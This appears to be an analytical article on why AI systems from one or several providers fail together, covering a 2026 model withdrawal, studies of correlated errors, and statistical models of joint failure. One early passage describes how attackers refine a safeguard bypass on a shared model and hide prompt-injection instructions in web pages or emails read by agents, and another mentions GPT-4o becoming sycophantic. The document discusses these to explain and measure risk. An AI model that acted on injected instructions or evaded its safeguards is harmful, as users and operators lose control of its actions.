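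Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 without warning in June 2026. According to the company's statement, quoted in Willison (2026), it received a US government order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the two models, wherever they lived. Anthropic argued that it had to disable the models for everyone, Fortune (2026) reported, though its less powerful models remained available. In its note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig writes that AI companies and their customers should now consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls might let a provider keep serving some customers.

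The order stemmed from a reported way around the models' safeguards, according to *US government forces Anthropic to pull its advanced AI models* (Siddiqui, 2026). Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor and that competing models had it too. The models came back on July 1, after 19 days, once the US Commerce Department had lifted its controls, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic could technically have restored them at any time but needed the government's permission.

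Schenck (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*, notes that the models had first appeared only three weeks before their return. They were therefore just days old when they disappeared, so few organisations can have come to depend on them. The same order against a model that had been in use for a year would have done far more damage. Every customer lost service because of a flaw that most had probably never encountered, so the response to a flaw can itself cause many deployments to fail at once.

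An attacker can develop one method for use against many products in advance, by trying thousands of phrasings on the shared model through an ordinary account. If the products are agents, the attacker may hide instructions in a web page or email that the agents will read (*prompt injection*). Trout and colleagues warn of injections that spread from one agent to the next, but write that researchers have only demonstrated such attacks and that none has caused a major loss.

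If the model runs on the provider's servers, the provider can block a known attack for all customers at once. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export Curbs* that Anthropic added a new *classifier*, a separate program that screens for attempts to exploit the model, before gradually restoring access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 across platforms. Customers who have downloaded a model's weights have to install any protection themselves, because the provider can't do it for them.

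### Why a shared fault does not reach everyone

Customers of the same provider often use different versions, settings and safeguards. In the worst hour of Claude's 2025 problems, bugs affected 16% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, and InfoQ reports that the symptoms and rates differed between hardware platforms. An attack that works on the base model may still fail against a product that filters its inputs or doesn't let its agent send money. Providers also offer several model families, which Trout and colleagues expect to fail in different ways.

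The same report argues that most application developers keep a backup from another provider ready, but it gives no figures for this. It also points out that companies replace AI technology so quickly that many flaws don't last long. That is an advantage, but frequent updates also create more opportunities for faults like the one in GPT-4o.

User settings offer limited protection because people tend to keep the default. After Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, it added several reminders that users could raise it, but most kept the new default.

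The other advantage of a shared model is that the provider can repair it centrally. OpenAI needed about a day to restore GPT-4o for everyone, whereas hundreds of separate models with the same flaw would have needed hundreds of repairs. The benefit depends on the source of the fault. Suppose that, of 50 deployments, 30 use the provider's latest version, 12 use an older one, and 8 run their own fine-tuned copies. A faulty update would affect only the first 30, and one rollback would repair them all. An error from the base model's original training might affect all 50. The provider's correction would reach the 30 at once, but the 12 would get it only when they changed version, and the 8 only after new fine-tuning. The 20 deployments that avoided the faulty update would therefore wait longer for this correction.

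## Why models from different companies make the same mistakes

A customer who buys from two providers has some protection against a faulty update at either one, but both models may still give the same wrong answer. In the agent experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, failures remained correlated even when the agents ran on different companies' models and worked separately.

Researchers had documented such shared errors before chatbots became common. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) drew on an audit of nine commercial systems from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others. The systems identified facial emotions, spoken commands or the mood of a text, and three of them were tested on each of eleven datasets. On one set of face photographs, the three had error rates of 28%, 34% and 39%. If their errors had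 been independent, all three would have been wrong on 3.8% of the photographs, but all three were wrong on 15.2%. On all eleven datasets, the *joint-failure rate*, the share of cases in which every system in a group fails, was higher than independent errors would produce.

Improvements to the systems did little for the people whom all of them had failed. On average, errors that both competitors also made were 27% of those a system could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct when it improved. Amazon's system for judging the mood of a text corrected 303 errors on one dataset in a year, none of which both competitors had also made. In *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), published by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Toups said the team could not establish why the products failed together because it knew nothing about their training data or underlying models.

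### Five possible causes

Developers train language models largely on text from the public internet, so models from different companies can learn the same false claims. A developer may also train a model on another model's answers, which can pass on that model's errors. Similar feedback training, which rewards highly rated answers, is another possible cause. If raters at different companies all prefer confident answers, the companies' models may all become overconfident.

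Models can also agree on a wrong answer because the question is hard or ambiguous, or because the answer key is wrong. Programs written by separate teams similarly tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Errors may converge as models improve, because models stop making mistakes on easy questions, where their errors used to differ, and still make them on hard ones. Better models may also have learned from more of the same text, which could explain part of the convergence.

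| Possible cause | How errors become alike | Evidence that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping training text | Several models learn the same false claim | Models of one design share fewer errors after training on separate collections of text |
| Training on other models' outputs | One model copies another's errors | Agreement with the copied model falls when the developer leaves its outputs out |
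| Similar feedback methods | Raters reward the same faults | Errors are more alike after the feedback stage than before it |
| Hard, ambiguous or flawed questions | The question misleads unrelated systems, and often people | Agreement falls when experts correct the question or supply missing facts |
| Convergence with improvement | Only the hardest errors remain | Agreement rises with accuracy even among models that learned from different text |

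Outsiders can run the first three tests on small models but not on the leading ones, because companies don't release those models' training data and intermediate versions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied AI judges, which are models that choose the better of two answers. They gave three small models 100 steps of feedback training. The *pairwise correlation* of the judges' errors, which is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide, fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. Feedback training at large companies is much longer, so this result is weak evidence about its effects. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a study of hiring, cites one experiment that traced models' biases mainly to their initial training data and another in which feedback training made outputs considerably more uniform. Both causes may well contribute.

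### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other, Helm, run by Stanford. For the third, the researchers asked models to score how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and scored 450 of the pairs by hand for comparison.

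For the leaderboards, the researchers counted how often both models in a pair chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. For the résumés, they measured how strongly one model's differences from the human scores correlated with the other's. They then used a regression to estimate how each characteristic of a pair was related to agreement, holding the others constant.

| | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés |
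|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 | 20 |
| Answers per model | 12,032 | 14,042 | 1,800 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% | Not applicable |
| Rate if models picked wrong options at random | 12.7% | 33.3% | Not applicable |
| Effect of sharing a company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points | +0.02 in correlation, not clearly different from zero |
| Effect when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points | +0.09 in correlation |
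| Variation between pairs explained | 34% | 61% | 42% |

On Hugging Face, where many models are modified versions of others, sharing a basic architecture added another 7.6 points. Accuracy mattered on all three datasets, even for models from different companies.

The regression helps explain why some pairs agree more than others, but not why nearly all pairs agree so much. Two Hugging Face models of average accuracy, with different makers and architectures, still chose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time when both were wrong, which is three times the random rate. Most of the agreement must therefore come from something that affects almost every model, or from the questions themselves.

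Models from different companies may also be more closely related than their names suggest. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Agreement this close suggests that the two products used the same model, or that one learned directly from the other, rather than that they were merely trained in similar ways.

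### Tempting options and flawed questions

The random rate in this comparison assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, but people who write exam questions usually try to include a tempting one. Suppose 80% of the models that miss a question choose one wrong option and 10% choose each of the other two. Two models with nothing else in common would then choose the same wrong option 66% of the time when both miss the question (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), which is more than the 60% on Helm. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. The causes overlap, because training on certain kinds of text may be what makes a model likely to choose a particular wrong option.

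Fifteen models agreed even more closely on a test of Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) gave them 305 four-option questions. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may be somewhat too high, because the paper doesn't explain how it counted questions that only one model missed, where agreement is automatic. Even so, the shared errors clearly made majority voting less accurate. A majority vote of all fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4%.

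The models got the ten hardest questions wrong for different reasons. Two questions asked about a government resolution that the models had not been given, and one asked about a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for their training. One had a contradictory option, "thirty percent (10%)". In two others the right answer was "both" or "none", which models tend to avoid in favour of a concrete option. Only this last tendency looks like a weakness in the models themselves. However, most errors were on the 205 questions that some models answered correctly, so flawed questions can't explain the whole pattern.

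A test's format can also create patterns in models' errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked at which questions 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from general skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model. Ali linked what remained, which was marginal, partly to two pairs of near-duplicate models.

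Comparing models with people helps show whether the models share mistakes because the cases are hard or because their training has gaps. Toups and colleagues compared them on photographs of skin disease and found that dermatologists succeeded and failed on the same cases even more consistently than the models did, which suggests that some cases are hard for everyone. But the models' results were more alike on darker skin than on lighter skin, and the dermatologists' were not. A shortage of dark skin in the models' training images could explain this difference more easily than difficulty alone.

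### Do models that write alike fail alike?

If similar training causes shared errors, it should also leave traces in how models write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They then measured how much the texts of any two models had in common by compressing them, much as a computer makes a zip file. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed length of text *x*, the distance between two texts is

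(*C*(*xy*) − the smaller of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)) ÷ the larger of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)

where *xy* is the two texts joined together. Two texts that each compress to 500 bytes have a distance of 1 if they need 1,000 bytes together, but only 0.6 if shared phrasing lets the program store both in 800. Some of this distance merely reflects how often each character occurs. The researchers therefore shuffled each text, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distance that the shuffled texts could predict.

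The researchers compared the result with the models' errors on ten benchmarks. Their measure of shared errors adjusts for each model's error rate and for how strongly each question's wrong options attracted the other 36 models, so it avoids much of the problem with tempting options. Models that wrote less alike shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after the researchers controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). Agreement beyond chance was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar.

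This is some of the better evidence that shared errors come partly from the models, not just the questions. But the relation is weak, since a correlation of that size accounts for less than 5% of the variation in ranks. It also depends on the shuffling correction, because the uncorrected distance showed a slight relation in the opposite direction. Similar writing could come from shared text, copied outputs or similar feedback, and the method can't separate these causes.

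### Does it matter which company made the model?

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more than models from different companies on both leaderboards. But when Manrique and colleagues grouped models by how often they chose the same option, the groups followed capability rather than company. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

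That result may come from the measure alone, because it also counts agreement on right answers. Opus was right on 86.9% of questions, Gemini on 90.5% and Sonnet on 80.3%. Even if their errors were unrelated, Opus would agree with Gemini on about 79% of questions and with Sonnet on about 71%, because two accurate models are often both right. The grouping therefore doesn't show that the company is irrelevant to errors.

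Hossain and colleagues looked only at errors and still found no advantage in using judges from different companies. The average error correlation was 0.42 between leading judges from different companies and 0.40 between judges from the same company, though the same-company figure rests on only three models, all Google's Gemini. Between a leading judge and a smaller, openly available one, the average was 0.07. Part of that drop comes from the difference in error rates. The leading judges erred on about 11% of items and the smaller ones on about 34%, so the correlation could not have exceeded about 0.49 even if the smaller judges had repeated every error of the leading ones.

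The studies also measured different things. Kim and colleagues tested whether two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while Hossain and colleagues tested whether models are wrong on the same items. The first measure is uninformative when a question has only two options, because models that are both wrong must have given the same answer. For example, *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that four models gave the same wrong yes-or-no answer to 172 of 3,000 questions about writing systems. This result shows how often all four were wrong together, but not whether they would choose the same wrong answer if there were several.

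The choice of models probably matters most. Hugging Face's leaderboard includes many closely related models, and sharing a company had a larger effect there than high accuracy did. On Helm, which concentrates on larger companies' models, accuracy had about six times the effect of sharing a company. This fits the results for the leading judges. Models from one company seem to share errors mainly when one derives from another, and choosing models from different companies offers little assurance against shared errors when both are near the top in accuracy.

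Mistakes in the answer key could also make the best models' errors look more correlated than they are. Suppose 4% of the reference answers are wrong, and two judges otherwise err independently on 4% of items. Each would appear to be about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.46, because both would be marked wrong whenever they correctly contradicted the key. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels hardly changed the correlation among their smaller judges, but those judges already made so many errors that a few more had little effect. They also adjusted for how hard each item was for the smaller judges, and the correlation among the leading judges stayed at about 0.47. This result is evidence against ordinary difficulty as the explanation, but the adjustment would only partly remove the effect of a faulty key.

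### Forecasts, and whether people copied the bias

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the errors of each pair of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. They barely changed when Spiro left out questions whose outcomes were probably in the models' training data.

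This number is less striking than it looks, because both errors in a pair contain the same outcome. Imagine two computers that pick every forecast at random between 0 and 1, when half the questions end in yes. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each forecast a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is

(1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

although the computers have nothing in common. The real models forecast much better than that, so the example doesn't prove their errors unrelated. But a correlation of 0.77 on this measure is weak evidence of a shared flaw. Spiro contrasts it with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which is a fair comparison only if those values come from the same measure on similar questions. The better evidence of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

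In the second part, Spiro asked whether human forecasters had picked up the models' bias. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Spiro compared Metaculus's combined human forecast from before that month with the one from the following February. The forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. They had also moved towards the eventual outcomes, as forecasts usually do when news comes in, and after Spiro adjusted for this, no clear influence of the models remained (*p* = 0.36). The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, so a modest influence remains possible. Metaculus forecasters were also considerably more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them, so less expert users may behave differently.

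A third comparison tested whether people and models make mistakes in the same subjects. The correlation between human and model error patterns across five subjects was 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards. Spiro concludes that the models learned existing human biases from their training text. That is plausible, but five subjects, with only 60 questions from the later period, are very little evidence.

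### Hiring and medicine since 2023

Early concern about people whom every system fails led to larger studies, particularly of hiring. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been unsuitable for the job. The rate was higher still when all employers used the same model. In a second simulation, each employer could fill only one post. Sharing one model then helped the applicants who were hired get employers they preferred, because the same people received several offers and could choose.

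*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4 million real applications to 156 employers, all of which used screening algorithms from one vendor, pymetrics. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. An applicant would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The records show that such exclusion happens outside simulations, but they cover only one vendor's products, and a rejection is not necessarily a mistake. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* describes an opposing concern, that equally accurate models may give the same person excessively different results.

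Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven AI systems on 32 real patient cases, most with X-rays or other scans. All seven failed 11 of the cases. On one hip X-ray, every system missed the same second fracture, and in 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases a majority chose the same wrong option. Each system failed at least three-quarters of the cases, so all seven would have failed about six even if their failures were independent. The researchers attribute the excess to shared training data. However, they picked each case because it contained something they expected to mislead an AI system, which would also make the systems fail together.

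## The statistics of failing together

Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading AI judges from different companies. Combined with the number of judges on a panel, this figure can be used to estimate how many independent opinions the panel is worth. It isn't enough to work out how often the whole panel is wrong at once.

### What averaging cannot remove

Suppose a hospital averages several AI systems' forecasts of tomorrow's emergency arrivals. Each system's error varies from day to day with *variance* σ², the average squared distance of the error from its mean. The square root, σ, is roughly the size of a typical miss. If every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, each pair has *covariance* ρσ², which measures how much the two errors vary together.

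The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariance of every system with every other. For *N* systems, that makes *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances. Dividing the sum by *N* to get the average divides its variance by *N*²:

variance of the average = [*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²] ÷ *N*² = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

The term (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* shrinks as the hospital adds systems. The term ρσ² doesn't contain *N*, so it stays the same however many systems the hospital buys. If each forecast typically misses by 10 patients, the average misses by:

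| Number of systems | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| No limit | 0 | 3.2 | 6.5 |

With ρ = 0.42, a hundred systems are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise that figure above 1/ρ, or about 2.4. Most of the benefit comes from the first few systems. If correlations differ between pairs, the same formula holds with their average in place of ρ, provided the systems are about equally accurate.

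The formula leaves out bias the systems share. Correlation measures only how errors vary around their means, so if every system forecasts ten too many patients every day, the average forecast is also ten too high. In Spiro's forecasting study, all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", and averaging their forecasts would not have corrected that.

### Why correlation does not determine the joint-failure rate

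A hospital with two backups for its assistant needs to know the joint-failure rate β, which is how often all three systems fail together. Knowing every pairwise correlation isn't enough to calculate β.

In this example, three systems, A, B and C, each answer half of all questions wrongly. A and B fail independently. The table shows how often each pattern of right and wrong answers occurs for three versions of C.

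| A, B, C | C is wrong when exactly one of A and B is wrong | C is independent of both | C is wrong when A and B are both right or both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong, wrong, wrong | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| wrong, wrong, right | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| wrong, right, wrong | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| right, wrong, wrong | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| wrong, right, right | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| right, wrong, right | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
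| right, right, wrong | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| right, right, right | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| **Joint-failure rate β** | **0** | **1/8** | **1/4** |
| Majority is wrong | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

In every column, any two systems are wrong together on exactly a quarter of the questions, as independent systems would be. All the pairwise correlations are therefore zero, yet β is 0, 1/8 or 1/4. The last row runs in the opposite direction to β. The version of C that never leaves all three systems wrong gives the worst majority vote, because whenever any system is wrong, a second one is too, and the two outvote the one that is right. A low β helps someone who can tell which system is working, as is usually possible in an outage, but it may be of little use to someone who has to rely on a vote.

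Overload can produce much the same pattern as the puzzle. Suppose providers A and B each fail on 1% of days, independently. Provider C can absorb the customers of one failed rival but collapses if both fail. Unrelated failures bring C's total to 1% of days as well. The correlation between C and either rival is then only about 0.01, too small to notice in practice. Yet all three fail together on one day in 10,000, a hundred times as often as independent providers would.

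Statisticians face the same difficulty with extreme events. *Tail-dependence, exceedance sets, and metric embeddings* (Janßen, Neblung and Stoev, 2022) shows that pairwise measurements of extreme behaviour determine the behaviour of a larger group only in special cases.

### Measuring dependence between extremes

Many failures vary in degree. A hospital and a bank might each count their assistants' wrong answers every day, and most days will be unremarkable. The pairwise correlation between these counts gives every day equal weight, so it mostly reflects the ordinary ones. Incident responders care more about whether the worst days coincide.

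To compare two quantities with different scales, statisticians replace each value by its rank. If *F*(*X*) is the share of days on which the hospital's count is no higher than *X*, then *F*(*X*) > 0.99 picks out the hospital's worst 1% of days. The same step with the bank's count *Y* and its own function *G* picks out the bank's. At any level *u*, the chance that the hospital is having a very bad day, given that the bank is, is

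χ(*u*) = P(*F*(*X*) > *u* given that *G*(*Y*) > *u*)

*Tail dependence*, χ, is the limit of χ(*u*) as *u* approaches 1 and the definition of a bad day becomes stricter. If χ is 0.25, about one in four of the bank's most extreme days is just as extreme for the hospital. If χ is 0, that share falls toward zero as *u* approaches 1. *Extreme value methods for estimating rare events in Utopia* (2023) extends the definition to a group of any size by dividing the chance that all its members exceed *u* together by 1 − *u*.

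A χ of zero doesn't mean that two quantities are independent, as *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* points out. Their worst days may still coincide far more often than chance would predict, with the overlap shrinking only slowly as the level rises. For such pairs, statisticians use a companion measure that *Continuous mixtures of Gaussian processes as models for spatial extremes* (2026) credits to Coles and colleagues (1999):

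χ̄ = limit of 2 log P(*F*(*X*) > *u*) ÷ log P(*F*(*X*) > *u* and *G*(*Y*) > *u*) − 1

If each quantity has chance *p* of being extreme, and the chance that both are extreme is roughly *p*^*k*, the formula becomes χ̄ = 2/*k* − 1. Independent quantities have *k* = 2, because their chances multiply, so χ̄ is 0. If χ is above zero, the joint chance shrinks only in proportion to *p*, so *k* = 1 and χ̄ is 1. Between these cases, χ̄ shows how quickly joint extremes become rarer as *p* falls. At χ̄ = 0.5, *k* is 4/3, so redefining bad days to be ten times rarer for each quantity makes joint bad days a little over twenty times rarer, compared with a hundred times rarer under independence.

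Researchers calculate χ(*u*) at several levels and look at the trend. *An utopic adventure in the modelling of conditional univariate and multivariate extremes* (2023) found that the estimates for every pair among three variables fell towards zero as the level rose, which suggests that χ is zero even though the variables are somewhat dependent. *Nonparametric estimation of extremal dependence* (2014) found signs of a positive χ between the share returns of two American banks, JP Morgan and Citibank.

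### Gaussian and t copulas

A *copula* is a function that describes how quantities move together, separately from how each behaves alone. Sklar proved in 1959 that the joint distribution of two quantities can always be written as

P(*X* ≤ *x* and *Y* ≤ *y*) = *C*(*F*(*x*), *G*(*y*))

where *C* is the copula. It contains everything that remains once ranks have replaced the original values. A statistician can therefore model the hospital's counts and the bank's counts one at a time, and then choose a copula to link them. The choice makes little difference on ordinary days and a great deal on extreme ones.

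The *Gaussian copula* is the pattern of ranks produced by two normal variables with correlation ρ. Its χ is zero for every ρ below 1, and *Nonparametric estimation of extremal dependence* gives its χ̄ as ρ. So even with a correlation of 0.9, the fraction of worst days that the two variables share falls toward zero as the cutoff for "worst" becomes more extreme.

The *t copula* starts from the same correlated pair but divides both values by one shared random number, which is drawn afresh each time. Usually this number is close to 1 and changes little. Occasionally it is close to zero, and then both values become very large at once. A setting called the degrees of freedom, ν, controls how often this happens, with low values making it more frequent. Krock, Monahan and Stein (2022), in *Teleconnected warm and cold extremes of North American wintertime temperatures*, give the resulting tail dependence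 as

χ = 2*T*(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)))

where *T* is the cumulative distribution of Student's t with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. For ρ = 0.5 and ν = 4, the value in brackets is −1.29 and χ is about 0.25. Even with ρ = 0, χ would be about 0.08, because the shared divisor still affects both values.

The next table compares the copulas at two levels, assuming one observation a day.

| | Independent | Gaussian, ρ = 0.5 | t, ρ = 0.5, ν = 4 |
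|---|---|---|---|
| Both have a 1-in-100 day | once in 27 years | once in 2.1 years | once in about a year |
| Both have a 1-in-1,000 day | once in 2,700 years | once in 50 years | once in 10 years |
| χ(*u*) at the 1-in-100 level | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| χ(*u*) at the 1-in-1,000 level | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| χ, the limit | 0 | 0 | 25% |

The t copula produces joint bad days about 2.2 times as often as the Gaussian at the 1-in-100 level and 4.9 times as often at the 1-in-1,000 level, and the ratio keeps growing at more extreme levels. A planner who fits a Gaussian copula to ordinary days and extrapolates could therefore underestimate the frequency of the worst joint days by a factor of about five. The Gaussian figures are also far from those for independence, even though the Gaussian χ is zero. In practice, χ(*u*) at a level responders might face is often more useful than the limit.

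Looking at each system separately would not reveal the difference. In *When Marginals Match but Structure Fails*, Riasat (2026) drew 100,000 pairs from each kind of copula, using the same ρ and the same normal distribution for every variable. The individual distributions were visually indistinguishable, but joint extremes were considerably more common under the t copula. The teaching slides *Quantitative Risk Management* (Embrechts, Frey and colleagues, 2020) list as a fallacy the belief that two individual distributions and a correlation determine the joint behaviour. They show four samples from different copulas, all with normal individual distributions and a correlation of about 0.7.

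Two of those four copulas treat high and low extremes differently. Under the Gumbel copula, very high values tend to coincide and very low ones don't, while the Clayton copula has the opposite pattern. A Gumbel copula might suit error counts, since a shared fault can make many systems unusually bad on the same day, but no obvious mechanism would make them all unusually good.

Chicheportiche (2013), in *Non-linear Dependences in Finance*, observes that practitioners often treat linear correlation as the only kind of dependence. This works when small disturbances have small consequences, but fails when there are thresholds, delays or avalanches. AI services have many thresholds, such as the point where a provider runs out of capacity and starts rejecting requests.

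### Why common shocks suit outages better

Tail dependence is an awkward measure for outages in this sense, because it is a limit over increasingly extreme values and a deployment either works or doesn't. Copulas are also less appealing, because many different ones can fit the same record of working and failing. The copula is unique only for continuous quantities, as Frahm, Junker and Schmidt (2005) note in *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient*.

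The common-shock model, familiar from the example of fifty deployments, avoids both problems. If *s* is the chance of a shock and *q* the chance that a given deployment fails on any other day, the joint-failure rate of *N* deployments is

β = *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*^*N*

Since *q*^*N* soon becomes negligible, β settles at *s*. In that example, each deployment failed on 1% of days, with *s* and *q* both about 0.5%. Any two of them fail together on 0.5025% of days, compared with 0.01% if they were independent, which gives a pairwise correlation of

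(0.005025 − 0.0001) ÷ (0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.50

A Gaussian copula can reproduce exactly the same figures for every pair. Imagine that each deployment has a hidden stress level, that these levels follow a bell curve, and that a deployment fails when its level passes a threshold that it exceeds on 1% of days. If the hidden levels have a correlation of 0.88, any two deployments again fail together on 0.5025% of days. For larger groups the models disagree:

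| Deployments in the group | All fail, independent | All fail, Gaussian | All fail, common shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01% of days | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | about 0.35% | 0.50% |
| 10 | practically never | about 0.14% | 0.50% |
| 50 | practically never | about 0.05% | 0.50% |

All fifty deployments fail together about once in 200 days under the common-shock model and about once in five years under the Gaussian model. Telling the two models apart requires records of larger groups failing together, or knowledge of how the deployments fail, because no amount of data about pairs could do it.

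The common-shock model has another advantage: its quantities correspond to things engineers can look for, whereas nobody can inspect a hidden correlation of 0.88. A shock is an event with a date and a cause, such as the file that Cloudflare sent to its entire network in November 2025. An operator can count such events and reduce *s* by releasing updates in stages.

The basic model is too severe because it assumes that a shock disables every deployment. A more realistic model gives each deployment an independent chance *h* of failing when a shock occurs. With *h* = 80%, a shock disables 40 of the 50 deployments on average, but it disables all 50 only about once in 70,000 shocks. The joint-failure rate is then almost zero, even though responders still face about 40 failures at once. For large groups, the number of simultaneous failures is therefore a better guide to the workload than β. Analysts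 can also model a separate shock for each dependency, such as the cloud region or the base model, so that each shock affects only the deployments that share that dependency.

### What climate science calls compound events

A *compound event*, a term from climate science, is a combination of hazards or failures whose joint effect exceeds that of any one alone. *Unravelling compound risks of hydrological extremes in a changing climate* (Chun, Octavianti et al., 2024) reviewed 277 papers on floods, droughts and related hazards, and sorted compound events into four types, drawing on Zscheischler et al. (2020). Most of these types have a reasonable counterpart in AI.

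| Type | What happens | Weather example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconditioned | An existing condition makes a hazard worse | Heavy rain on soaked ground | An assistant fails after staff have forgotten the manual procedure |
| Multivariate | Several drivers act together | Heavy rain with strong wind | Several changes to GPT-4o, each apparently beneficial, together made it sycophantic |
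| Successive in time | One hazard follows another | A long drought, then intense rain | On July 23, 2026, returning traffic may have set off a second disruption at OpenAI |
| Spread over space | Hazards in several places add up | Extreme cold in North America with storms in Europe | Only a loose one, with organisations in place of locations |

The rain-and-wind example comes from *Identifying regions of concomitant compound precipitation and wind speed extremes over Europe* (2023), and the transatlantic example comes from *A statistical physics and dynamical systems perspective on geophysical extreme events* (2023). Swings from drought to heavy rain have become markedly more common worldwide since 1980, according to *CDEP Agent* (2026).

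The types can overlap. Chun and colleagues illustrate preconditioning with heavy rain that triggers a flood and then a landslide, but the same example could illustrate events successive in time. They also found no clear guidance on how close together two hazards must be to count as one sequence. For responders, the relevant gap is probably the time they need to recover. If two outages occur a week apart, a provider's engineers who fixed the first within hours may treat them as unrelated, while a clinic still correcting records after the first experiences them as a single event.

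The spatial type fits AI least well. Distant places usually share less weather, but companies on different continents may still use the same model. The concern with the total burden still applies. Chun and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which authority is responsible for each part of such an event, and rethinking how emergency services and funding are distributed. Fire agencies have a similar concern when several regions burn at once.

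Two things that seem to balance each other can both reach extremes at the same time. Krock and colleagues studied winters in which extreme warmth in Alaska coincided with extreme cold much further south. Standard methods for extremes would miss this because they detect places that are extreme in the same direction. Similarly, when one AI provider's traffic collapses, its rival's may reach a record high, so that both have a crisis on the same day.

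### How little a short record can show

Krock and colleagues had 3,940 winter days of temperatures for each location. Few AI deployments have run that long, and hardly any on an unchanged model. Suppose the hospital and the bank each have three years of daily error counts, or 1,095 days, so that the worst 1% is 11 days for each. If two of those days coincide, the overlap is clearly more than chance, since independent counts would share about a tenth of a day on average. But it is almost no evidence about which copula is right. If the 11 days are treated as separate trials, the probability that exactly two coincide is 26% under the Gaussian copula and 22% under the t copula. At the 1-in-1,000 level, each organisation has only one day to compare.

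Even a large sample can fail to show whether χ is zero. Frahm and colleagues drew 2,000 points from a mixture of two normal distributions, with 70% from one and 30% from another that had higher values and a stronger correlation. Any such mixture has a χ of zero, yet the estimates at every threshold were nearly the same as for a Gumbel copula with a χ of 0.64. The mixture is a plausible model of an AI service that has ordinary days and occasional days when a shared fault raises everyone's errors. A planner would be right to treat the two cases alike at any level within the data, whatever the true value of χ.

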